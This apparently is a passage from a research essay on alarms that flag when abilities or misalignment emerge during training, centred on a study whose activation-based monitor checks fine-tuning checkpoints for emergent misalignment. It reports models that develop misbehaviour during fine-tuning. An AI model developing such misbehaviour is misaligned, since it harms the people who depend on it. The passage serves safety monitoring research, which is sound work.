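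If an alarm goes off before the ability emerges, the evaluation it triggers may find nothing, making a correct warning look just like a false alarm. Howe's rule indicates when to test again for induction, but for an unknown ability the developer would have to keep testing for an unknown period or try to bring out the partly formed ability, for example with brief fine-tuning. An alarm that goes off exactly when the ability emerges might be easier to use.

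Nghiem and colleagues propose this kind of trigger for emergent misalignment. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, their monitor runs the model on 115 neutral prompts and reads its activations, without generating any answers. A full behavioural test requires the model to write answers and GPT-4o to grade them. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, the monitor went off at or before the point where the misbehaviour passed its threshold, which is early enough to trigger a full test. At the reported error rates, a developer would have run the full test at about 218 of the 468 checkpoints and missed about 4 of the 217 dangerous ones. In normal use, where dangerous checkpoints are presumably much rarer, the developer could skip a larger share of the full tests.

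The study also includes a baseline that uses only the weights. It measures the size of the adapter's weight update, in total or layer by layer. Nghiem and colleagues report that their monitor outperformed simple baselines of this kind. However, the monitor had to be calibrated on checkpoints with known rates of misbehaviour, and it may need recalibrating when the model or training method changes.

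Researchers could test an unnamed alarm on abilities that its designers don't know about, since nobody can build a blocked run for an ability that nobody has thought of. One team would train small models on data that teaches several abilities, leaving each ability out of some of the runs. Another team would submit a frozen weight-only alarm without being told what the abilities were. The first team would then compare how many abilities the alarm found, and how soon, with the results of a fixed schedule that used the same number of evaluations.
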